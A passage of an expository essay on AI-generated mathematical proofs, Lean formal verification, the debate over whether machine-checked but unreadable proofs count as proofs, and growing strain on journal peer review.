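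De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current way of running outside checkers will not scale that far. The Riemann export is 61.6 gigabytes, and at the same size per line, a billion lines would take up about 3.6 terabytes.

### How much is left for the expert

With a formal proof, the expert reads the statement and its definitions and leaves the rest to the machine. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's statement amounts to this:

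For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function. A number theorist can check each condition. The statement would be false if it did not exclude −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeta function is also zero but the real part is not 1/2. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

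The reader must also check that Lean's ζ is the function Riemann meant. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a 14-page article, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they built this part of the library. The written version of Alpöge's proof has more than 250,000 pages, making it about 18,000 times as long. At 15 minutes per page, the article takes three and a half hours to read and the proof takes 62,500 hours, or about 31 years of full-time work.

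This comparison slightly understates the remainder, because the article describes the definitions without reproducing every line of code. Sutherland's export of Alpöge's five main statements, with the library material behind them, gives a more cautious estimate. It contains 51,692 definitions and theorems, compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof, which is 3.5 percent by count and 0.6 percent by file size. Much of the export is proofs that the kernel has checked, so the part that needs a human reader is even smaller.

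A formal proof reduces the breadth a reader needs as much as it reduces the time. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, but understanding the theorem's statement takes little more than a university course in complex analysis. In the inequality from the first section, the required breadth *B* and the hours *h* both drop to what is needed to understand the statement. The formal proof works like a very long certificate, and the second premise fails here as it did for the Jacobian counterexample. The fourth premise also fails, at least on whether the theorem is true.

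The Riemann hypothesis is a favorable case because its terms are old and Mathlib already included them. When Buzzard wrote his post, just stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of the classification rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A specialist reading 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours to read them, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

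He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. If a faulty definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But the proof does not rule out a faulty definition that added something extra to the list, because every finite simple group would still appear on it.

Definitions have an advantage over proofs because people can check them once and use them in many theorems. Experts had vetted Mathlib's zeta function before anyone knew that Alpöge would need it. But AI now writes libraries too. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that contains Axiom's statement, already has more than 3 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.5 million, and is growing fast. If it gains definitions faster than people read them, the shortage of checkers will return, this time for definitions instead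 of proofs.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows with *n*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. By 2024, decades of research had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes AI-generated proofs that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which OpenAI released in October and November 2026.

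In October OpenAI showed the first half of the result, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and researchers soon worked through it themselves. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Amir Shpilka wrote *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). The second half, that no method can do better, came in November in a 111-page paper with a Lean formalization of the exact value. When Maier wrote about the paper at the end of November, nobody had reported a specialist's assessment of it or an independent check of the Lean proof.

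The file with the formal statement is short enough to read. It describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent is the lowest growth rate in the number of operations that such programs can achieve. The theorem states that this exponent is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

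These programs, unlike those in the paper, cannot divide. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields division can be removed without changing it. The paper also gives a bound for each matrix size *n* of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 131,072 for 256-by-256 matrices. The Lean theorem does not include this bound, so anyone who needs it has to rely on the written proof.

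*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the little-known website Go Check Yourself, describes an independent rebuild of the formalization, which has 592 modules and 257,771 lines. Two kernels accepted it with only the three standard axioms. The audit also covers a consequence that had excited specialists, a new lower limit on the size of ordinary logic circuits that detect repeated entries in a list. OpenAI's Lean code proves the limit for a more abstract kind of network, but OpenAI explains the step to ordinary circuits only in prose. Go Check Yourself formalized that step.

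### Verified software

A proof assistant can also check claims about programs, such as that a program never reads memory it should not. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. The verification took 20 person-years. Langley (2026) reports in *We have proof automation now* that the developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the system, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton had doubted since the 1970s that such long proofs could convince anyone, but for most software the labor alone made them impractical.

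Adam Langley expects language models to change this, because once the statement is correct, it hardly matters what the proof looks like. An AI system can write a long and ugly proof, and the kernel will check it by the same rules as an elegant one. He notes that a proof's form still matters in practice when people have to adapt it to changes in the program, or when it is so complicated that the checker can run out of memory.

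Even if proofs became easier to produce, they would cover only the properties that people choose to specify. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size would not show whether the program computes the right answers or how it behaves on larger inputs.

For many programs, nobody has written down what the right answers are. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines it. They had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line and prove theorems about the translations. One function counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. All proofs about this function assume that the step is not zero.

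The theorems are about the Lean copy, so they apply to the real program only if the copy behaves the same way. For example, CPython is written in C, whose unsigned whole numbers wrap around to zero when they get too large, so a copy with unlimited numbers could satisfy theorems that are false of the program. Andrews and Zhang therefore had the agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. These tests could still miss a rare difference, in which case a theorem proved about the copy might not hold for the program. The agents have finished about 16 percent of CPython. The work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

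### Where there is nothing to prove

The same weakness is greater when a program acts on the world. Suppose someone proves that the software in an infusion pump never exceeds the dose limit for a patient's weight. The patient can still get too much of the drug if a nurse enters the wrong weight or if the limit is too high. The proof ensures a safe dose only if its assumptions about nurses, patients and drugs are true, and a proof checker's kernel cannot check those assumptions.

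Most empirical claims, such as "this drug lengthens lives," do not follow from axioms and have no specification from which a proof could start. A statistician could formalize the related claim that, if doctors assigned the patients at random and recorded the outcomes accurately, a difference as large as the one observed would rarely arise by chance. Lean could confirm that this follows, and a formal check of the analysis would catch errors that referees often miss. It could not establish that the assignment was random or the records accurate. Even if Toner-Rodgers had submitted his study of AI in the laboratory with a proof of every statistical formula, and Lean had accepted them all, the economists who praised it would have known no more about whether the 1,018 scientists existed.

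## Whether a proof that nobody understands has been verified

People independent of Alpöge have checked his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and others can repeat the check, so it counts as verified in the sense used so far. Some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers think this sense leaves out the purpose of a proof. In their view, a proof succeeds only when people can follow it, and a file that a computer accepts but nobody can read is not yet a proof. Others reply that truth and understanding are separate goods, and that understanding can come later.

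The dispute goes back to the 1970s, but it had few practical consequences while people wrote nearly all proofs. It has had many more since October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model.

### The October 2026 release

OpenAI presented the manuscripts as full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports a company statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and selected which outputs to publish. That is roughly one published problem for every 11 attempted, though not an exact success rate, because OpenAI grouped related outputs. Disclosing the number of attempts partly answers Wood's worry that published successes hide the failures.

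OpenAI's introduction to the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Almost 400 of the manuscripts came with no Lean code. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) count only 162 machine-verified papers, about half the number that came with some code. The two numbers may differ because OpenAI has kept adding code, or because some of the code covers only part of a paper.

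Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one algebraic geometry paper and a construction that two others relied on. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The three withdrawals are about 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate because nobody had read most of the papers.

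Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, complains in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that, besides containing errors, the papers don't properly credit earlier ideas, are very hard to follow and in some cases promise code that is missing. She thinks a journal would reject them or send them back for revision. She also says that experts would soon have found similar results, and that some ChatGPT users already had and were writing them up properly.

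Some critics objected to OpenAI releasing the papers at all. OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The Association for Human Mathematics replied in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that the same group had advised companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

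The best-confirmed results are those that specialists have worked through, such as the faster method of matrix multiplication, and those whose Lean code proves what the paper says. Buzzard's counts leave about 250 results whose Lean code might do so.

### The argument that a proof needs readers

In a 1979 article against plans to prove software correct, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic argument that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many people read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. Proofs about programs, they said, are too long and tedious for anyone to treat this way, so they cannot earn the same trust. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out, their objection was that such proofs lack readers, not that machines check them badly.

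DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to OpenAI's release. They argue that confidence in a theorem comes from people examining its proof, and that people have too little attention to examine hundreds of dense AI proofs, so posting the proofs adds almost nothing to mathematics. They don't think checking the proofs by computer solves the problem, because the formal statement may be wrong, the checker may be faulty, and even a correct proof is useless if nobody can read it.

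DeMillo and Lipton's example of a wrong statement is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and for a solid shaped like a picture frame, the result is 0. Euler had an argument for his formula but no precise definition of the solids it covered, and mathematicians needed about another century of counterexamples to find one. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to prove theorems about similarly faulty definitions.

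Formal definitions can be faulty, as the mismatches Buzzard found between papers and code show. But a reader can look for such faults without reading the proof, and experts had done so in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal checkers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the certification of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this. A more modest version of the objection still holds. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* observes that someone could check one formal statement against another, but the process can end only when a person judges that the formal words mean what mathematicians mean.

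The objection that checkers may be faulty applies to everything a Lean user has to trust, including the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system they run on. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that inspecting a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the compiler may be compromised. DeMillo and Lipton add that a single false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything, so one flaw could undermine every proof that relies on it. They cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

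They overstate the danger in two places. They say users must also trust the AI model that wrote the proof, but the kernel checks the model's output. They also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean, although its bug was unrelated to Lean's. Human readers miss errors too. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes AI agents translating a difficult computer science proof into Lean, notes that gaps in published proofs can go unnoticed for years even after peer review. In October, a wrong sign spread from one manuscript to two others with no formal library involved. Showing that machine checking is imperfect does not settle the question that matters, which is whether it misses fewer errors than human reading.

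DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that nobody benefits from knowing only that a proof exists. This objection would stand even if Lean never made a mistake. Mathematicians value proofs for techniques they can apply elsewhere, and they can't learn a technique from a proof that nobody can read or from a machine's verdict that the proof is valid.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reach the same conclusion but trust the checker more. They argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without depending on anyone's testimony, because a mathematician can in principle check the whole argument alone. That requires a proof that people can understand and share.

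This argument depends heavily on the words "in principle." One person reading full time would need about 31 years to read the written version of the Riemann proof. Timothy Nguyen notes on Proofs and Prompts that some human proofs are also more than any individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took thousands of pages and decades of work. A mathematician who runs a checker on the Riemann file is relying on a tool, much as she relies on a calculator, rather than taking anyone's word for the proof.

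### The cost of unreadable solutions

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), Henry Cohn objects that AI systems often produce cryptic solutions full of needless calculation. These may be correct and contain important new ideas, but somebody else then has to do the unpleasant work of making them usable, for which mathematicians give little credit. This objection applies whatever counts as a proof. The title borrows a term from software engineering, where technical debt is the later work that hasty code creates. Human work is often similarly hard to use at first, but authors try not to leave it that way.

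Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the proof, so it has had little influence, even if it is valid. People who cannot follow a written proof also cannot tell whether it is right. With a machine-checked proof, they would know that the theorem is true, but they would still not understand the proof.

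The declaration by 25 Fields medalists, which the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026) summarizes in detail in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, makes the broadest case about harm. Mathematicians treat famous open problems as landmarks because solving one has usually required a new idea. People then discuss and simplify the solution until students can learn it, which may take decades. A solved problem is therefore taken as a sign of understanding, and the medalists fear that companies competing to solve problems will produce more solutions without the understanding. They also warn that rushed announcements leave too little time to write papers well and credit earlier work. They are concerned about students too, who develop their abilities by working on problems. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

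### The argument that understanding can come later

Nguyen agrees with the medalists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that this does not determine what counts as a valid proof, because the standard has changed before. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, then accepted symbolic calculation, and later proofs that depend on computers.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) defines mathematical knowledge as the results available to the community together with the evidence for them, and treats understanding separately. A machine-checked proof provides such evidence. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians could say publicly why they accepted the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument works and where else its ideas might lead.

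Hadari and Koberda also explain why even correct AI papers make readers uneasy. Suppose that a person and an AI system produce identical papers. The mathematics is the same, but readers can no longer infer from a paper that its author understood the argument, as they once could. Hadari and Koberda acknowledge that many of OpenAI's manuscripts include sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections, which counts against DeMillo and Lipton's picture of an unreadable maze. But the presence of an explanation does not show that anyone at OpenAI understood it.

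Mathematicians already use many theorems whose proofs they have not read. De Toffoli and Duede accept that specialists have to trust colleagues for tools from other areas, and Cohn describes human knowledge as a patchwork with enormous gaps. If people could know a theorem only by understanding its proof, most mathematicians would not know many of the theorems they cite. The critics can reply that somebody understood those proofs, whereas perhaps nobody has understood the Riemann proof. That difference affects what mathematicians can do with the proof more than whether they should believe the theorem.

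Knowing only that a theorem is true can also be useful. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is off by less than (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π) whenever *x* is at least 2,657. At *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, the error is less than one part in 10⁴⁶. Alpöge's proof removes the condition, and someone who uses the estimate doesn't need to know why the hypothesis holds. People can now also rely on the conclusions of the many other theorems that begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", although DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody systematically goes back to delete such conditions and that conditional results are valuable either way.

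The mathematician Emily Riehl thinks formal proof can save readers time. In Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*, she describes an argument that mathematicians should throw away an ordinary chatbot proof and ask for a formal one, which trusted software can check line by line. They would then read only proofs already known to be correct.

Formal proofs may also become easier to read. François Charton, an AI researcher, told Physics World that Lean proofs can be translated back into sketches that a human mathematician can engage with. The mathematician David Bessis doubts that people will learn much from such work as some companies do it, which he calls "AI slop". The sketches could also contain errors, since Lean has checked only the code.

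### What mathematicians have done with the results

The matrix multiplication result is the best evidence that people can quickly come to understand an AI proof. Pass soon re-proved the faster method independently, and Shpilka wrote an exposition of it. But this is a favorable case, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades and had every reason to read the solution immediately.

Someone has to organize the reading of less famous results. On October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, announced a public repository where anyone from students to professors can improve OpenAI's papers, and asked for volunteers to review revisions in particular fields. MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers, followed on November 13. Its founders write that they found OpenAI's collection intimidating and that each of them could judge only a small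 part of it, which is an example of the narrow expertise the first premise describes. Contributors can question one step, explain an idea or point out an earlier source without assessing the whole paper.

There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts people have read in full or rewritten. When MathHelm opened, its founders said that humans had not verified most of them. The widest individual survey, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), searched 38 of the 372 problem families for reusable constructions, inequalities and methods. That is about 10 percent of the collection after less than a month. Xie extracted the ideas and left their validity and novelty for later study, so even these 38 families are only partly understood.

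The amount of reading is large but not impossible. If checking a manuscript took 40 hours on average, the 719 that remain after the withdrawals would take about 29,000 hours, or about four hours for each of the 7,000 people who had signed the medalists' declaration by mid-September. Most of them could not check most of the papers, and a single careful reading falls far short of the teaching and simplifying that Cohn has in mind. Still, matching papers to willing experts is probably a bigger obstacle than the total number of hours.

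Mathematicians may not be willing to check and explain AI-generated proofs. MathHelm's founders state that mathematicians have no obligation to check AI-generated papers, while Huiberts holds that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it. OpenAI has promised to improve its write-ups and to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results. DeMillo and Lipton also cite Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating proofs of the same theorem. If he is right, a correct proof could delay understanding rather than lead to it. Two months of activity around the most famous results cannot show whether this is happening with less famous ones.

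### Where the disagreement is about a word

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. De Toffoli and Duede wrote in September that a Lean formalization "secures certainty" and is an important contribution. DeMillo and Lipton would no more ban machine-checked proofs than long calculations, and they accept that such proofs give people some rational grounds for belief. On the other side, Nguyen puts the value of mathematics in understanding, and the people who certified the Riemann proof said that it still had to be explained. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) takes a position between the two. According to the paper, there is no reason why AI should not eventually create new fields as well as solve problems, but human mathematics would keep its value even then.

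De Toffoli and Duede therefore disagree very little about the facts with the people who certified the Riemann proof. Both sides accept that Lean can establish a theorem and that mathematicians still lack an explanation of this one. The archive is a proof if "proof" means a complete derivation from axioms, but not yet if it means an argument that people can grasp and share. The choice of definition doesn't change whether the theorem has been verified.

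DeMillo and Lipton's disagreement is substantive, since they doubt that a checker's approval is enough without readers. People could investigate this by comparing how often formally checked and refereed theorems later turn out to be wrong. DeMillo and Lipton's position is much stronger for the manuscripts with no Lean code, because nobody has verified an informal proof until a competent person has read it, and probably no competent person has read most of these papers.

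They also propose a test for AI companies. The American Mathematical Society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings, so a company could choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and take questions from the audience. This would be a good way to find out whether anyone at the company understands the result, but a poor check on whether it is true. Alpöge, who says he has not mastered large parts of the Riemann argument, might well struggle with the questions, even though independent checkers have accepted every step.

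## Referees, delays and the supply of human reviewers

A paper without a formal proof needs a competent reader, so journals usually send it to referees. A referee is a specialist who reads a submission at an editor's request and recommends accepting, revising or rejecting it, usually without pay or public credit. Editors also reject many papers without consulting anyone, which is called desk rejection.

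Most journals ask referees whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is right, so they may reject a paper for reasons other than errors. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, *PLOS ONE* has asked only about soundness since its launch in 2006 and leaves readers to judge importance.

In most sciences, referees read a description of the work and rarely see the laboratory or the original records. A mathematics referee has the whole argument on the page and could check every line, but many do not. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in 2008 that the typical referee reads the introduction and the statements of the results, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems all right.

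A serious mistake can go unnoticed for years even in a paper with many careful readers. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky recalled that several groups of mathematicians had studied one of his papers in seminars from 1993 onward and used it in their own work. He did not discover that a key lemma was wrong until around 2000, when he lectured on the paper and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, checked each step. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He later promoted proof assistants.

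### How many errors referees find

Medical journals have measured how many errors referees catch by planting some in manuscripts. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major errors in it and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68 percent of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 15 who recommended acceptance had found 17 percent of the major errors.

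Two experiments at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gave similar results. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper, and their 221 reviewers commented on an average of two. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers a paper with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, or 29 percent, and training them barely helped.

Suppose each referee has a 30 percent chance of finding any given major error, independently of other errors and referees. A single referee then has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error in a paper with nine. But if a paper has only one major error, two referees will both miss it 49 percent of the time, and three will all miss it 34 percent of the time. These figures are optimistic because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

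There seems to be no comparable experiment with mathematical proofs. A mathematics referee can see more of the evidence than a medical referee, because nothing important is hidden in a hospital's records. But following a single argument may take days.

### How much the load has grown

The broadest data on journals come from ScholarOne, a submission system that many of them use. Delquié (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports that journals using it received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, they received 33 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025.

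Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, found that they rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 per quarter in 2025, compared with 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. He thinks careless AI-assisted papers could explain the pattern, but so could honest growth in new fields. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a journal that happened to have a quiet start to 2025 would fall into the smallest group and would probably grow anyway.

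The pool of reviewers grew by 54 percent between 2018 and 2025, according to Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne. But editors now need an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, nearly twice as many as in 2018, so only about 22 percent of invitations succeed, down from roughly 43 percent.

The number of reviews is

reviewers × invitations per reviewer × share of invitations that succeed

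If each reviewer had received as many invitations in 2025 as in 2018, journals would have obtained about 21 percent fewer reviews (1.54 × 0.22/0.43 ≈ 0.79), even though the pool of reviewers was 54 percent larger. To keep the number of reviews constant, editors had to send each reviewer about 27 percent more invitations. Submissions were growing, so editors probably sent more than that, and the total number of reviews may well have risen even though each one became harder to get.

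Refusals also cause delays. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. Since 100 invitations yield about 22 reviews, that is more than 18 days of waiting per review, although the delay is shorter when an editor invites several people at once.

Editors have protected reviewers by rejecting more papers without review. Dahl reports that these desk rejections rose by 72 percent between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions rose by 43 percent. Editors desk-rejected 1.69 papers for each one they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that the number of accepted papers grew by only about 17 percent.

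The management journal *Organization Science* has examined its own submissions in more detail. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions rose by 42 percent between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The study used a detection program to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. The number of abstracts with little or no AI writing fell, so abstracts with more AI writing account for the whole increase.

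After the release of ChatGPT, the journal received 1,190 manuscripts whose abstracts scored above 30 percent on the program's scale. Editors desk-rejected 62 percent of these, compared with 43 percent of the rest, but 454 manuscripts with high AI scores still reached reviewers. Among reviewed papers that received a decision, editors invited revisions for 15 percent of those with high AI scores, compared with 23 percent of the others.

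AI writing may be more common among authors whose papers would have been rejected anyway. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, they no longer found a significant link between AI writing and editors' decisions. They also found that AI writing rose more at business schools that had previously changed where they published in response to an influential list of journals. This fits their view that pressure to publish leads researchers to use AI to produce more papers instead of better ones.

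### Delays in mathematics

The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Preprints are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. By August, 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may be due to mathematicians disclosing AI use more readily, and neither figure measures how many more papers referees received.

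Publication in mathematics was slow long before this. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) measured the time from an article's appearance as a preprint to its publication in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Between 1996 and 2012, the yearly median was never below 526 days. Some of that time may have passed because authors waited for comments on the preprint before submitting it.

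The American Mathematical Society publishes a table of journal backlogs every year, most recently in its October 2026 *Notices*. The tables record how long authors wait at each journal, but they have to be combined to show a trend. In November theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, considered digitizing the past decade of tables to get a time series for each journal.

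Even with such a series, waiting times would be hard to compare between journals. *Hold On Hope*, an analysis of cell biology, points out that some journals "restart the clock" by rejecting a paper, inviting the authors to resubmit it and counting the wait only from the second submission.

### Good writing as a failing signal

Editors with too many submissions need a quick way to recognize promising ones, and sophisticated writing used to be a rough guide. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is, using 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024. They identified abstracts that AI had probably helped to write and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length.

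Achim notes that complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Because publication and reviewers' scores are themselves products of peer review, the study can show that writing has stopped predicting referees' judgements, but not whether those judgements are right.

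Complex writing was never a universal sign of quality. Gartenberg and colleagues used the same readability formula but treated complex writing as bad writing. At their journal, abstracts that were easier to read were more likely to pass the first screen.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors posted between 36 and 60 percent more preprints after their first AI-assisted one, depending on the archive. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because researchers in a productive period have more chances to post a paper that the detector flags. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and university if the quality of the writing no longer helps them judge a paper. That would replace a weak check of the work with trust in its source and make it harder for unknown researchers to get their work considered.

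### Three causes of delay

The inequality in the first section helps separate the reasons papers wait. More submissions raise *R*, narrower expertise raises *B/b*, and reviewers who decline invitations lower *H*.

The effect of volume can be sudden. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a journal as a queue. If the journal can complete μ papers a month and receives λ, the average time to a decision is

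*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose a journal can complete 10 papers a month and receives 8. It takes half a month on average to reach a decision on each paper. *Management Science* received 22 percent more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. The same increase would raise the hypothetical journal's submissions to 9.76 a month and its average decision time to more than four months. The editor could avoid this by asking reviewers to spend less time on each paper or by assigning fewer reviewers to it, but decisions would become less accurate.

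Reviewing is unpaid, which explains why a larger pool of reviewers has not solved the problem. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, suggest that reviewing has lost some of its appeal because preprints give everyone the early look at new work that only referees used to get. E-mailed invitations are also easier to ignore than personal letters. Silverchair found that personal relationships are the most effective way to find reviewers, but that editors rely most on the least effective methods.

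Resentment may further reduce the supply of reviewers for AI-generated mathematics. In the fall of 2026, an *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objected to an event at Caltech where participants would use AI to try to solve open problems, with $2 million in computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter complains that mathematicians have to verify the results, and that this labor is "uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged."

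Some papers are also hard to review because hardly anyone can follow them, and giving reviewers more time or money does little to help. The London Mathematical Society asks authors at two of its journals to write introductions that mathematicians outside the specialty can appreciate, but it accepts that mostly specialists will read the rest.

### The abc dispute

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture shows what happens when there are very few such specialists. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*, but there are exceptions. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is only 30. The conjecture says that, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many exceptions are strong enough that *c* exceeds the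 product raised to that power.

Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers totaling about 500 pages in August 2012. They used a theory he had developed largely on his own, with its own vocabulary, so number theorists had to learn the theory before judging the proof. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the proof with him in Kyoto for several days. Scholze and Stix concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating some objects as identical when he kept them distinct.

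In 2021 a journal run by Mochizuki's institute published the papers, but publication persuaded few of the doubters. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although the journal said he had taken no part in the decision.

The referees of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture had years to check it, and the dispute came down to one step, so neither a shortage of reviewer time nor the proof's length was the problem. The people who accepted that step had mostly learned the theory from Mochizuki or his close colleagues, which made it hard to find readers who were both competent and independent. When two groups of experts disagree about whether a step follows, referees have no further procedure for deciding who is right. A complete formal proof would settle that question, although people would still have to agree that it states the conjecture correctly. An AI system that invents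 its own theories could put referees in the same position, perhaps many times a year.

### How poor reviewing attracts submissions

Bergstrom and Gross model another way in which volume harms reviewing. Authors have some idea of how good their work is, so they don't send everything to the best journals. If publication in a leading journal is worth *v* to an author and submitting costs *c* in effort and waiting, it makes sense to submit only when

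probability of acceptance ≥ *c/v*

If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, authors will submit any paper with at least a 20 percent chance of acceptance. Suppose reviewers become overworked and less accurate. A mediocre paper's chance might rise from 15 to 25 percent because referees are more likely to misjudge it. Its author will then submit it, which leaves reviewers with even less time for each paper.

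This feedback can multiply a small increase in submissions. If 100 additional submissions lower the accuracy of review enough to attract another 50, and those attract 25 more, and so on, the total increase is 200. If each round attracted as many submissions as the one before, the load would keep growing until something else stopped it. Bergstrom and Gross do not estimate how strong the feedback is at real journals, but they suggest that it could explain why changes in reviewers' behavior after the COVID-19 pandemic have lasted so long.

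Competition between journals adds to the load, because authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. In an extreme version of the model, authors know exactly how good their work is and can try as many journals as they like. Only the best papers are then worth submitting, and all of them eventually get published, so the referees' work only discourages authors from submitting weaker ones. If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, the weakest paper submitted has a 20 percent chance of acceptance at each journal and needs an average of five attempts.

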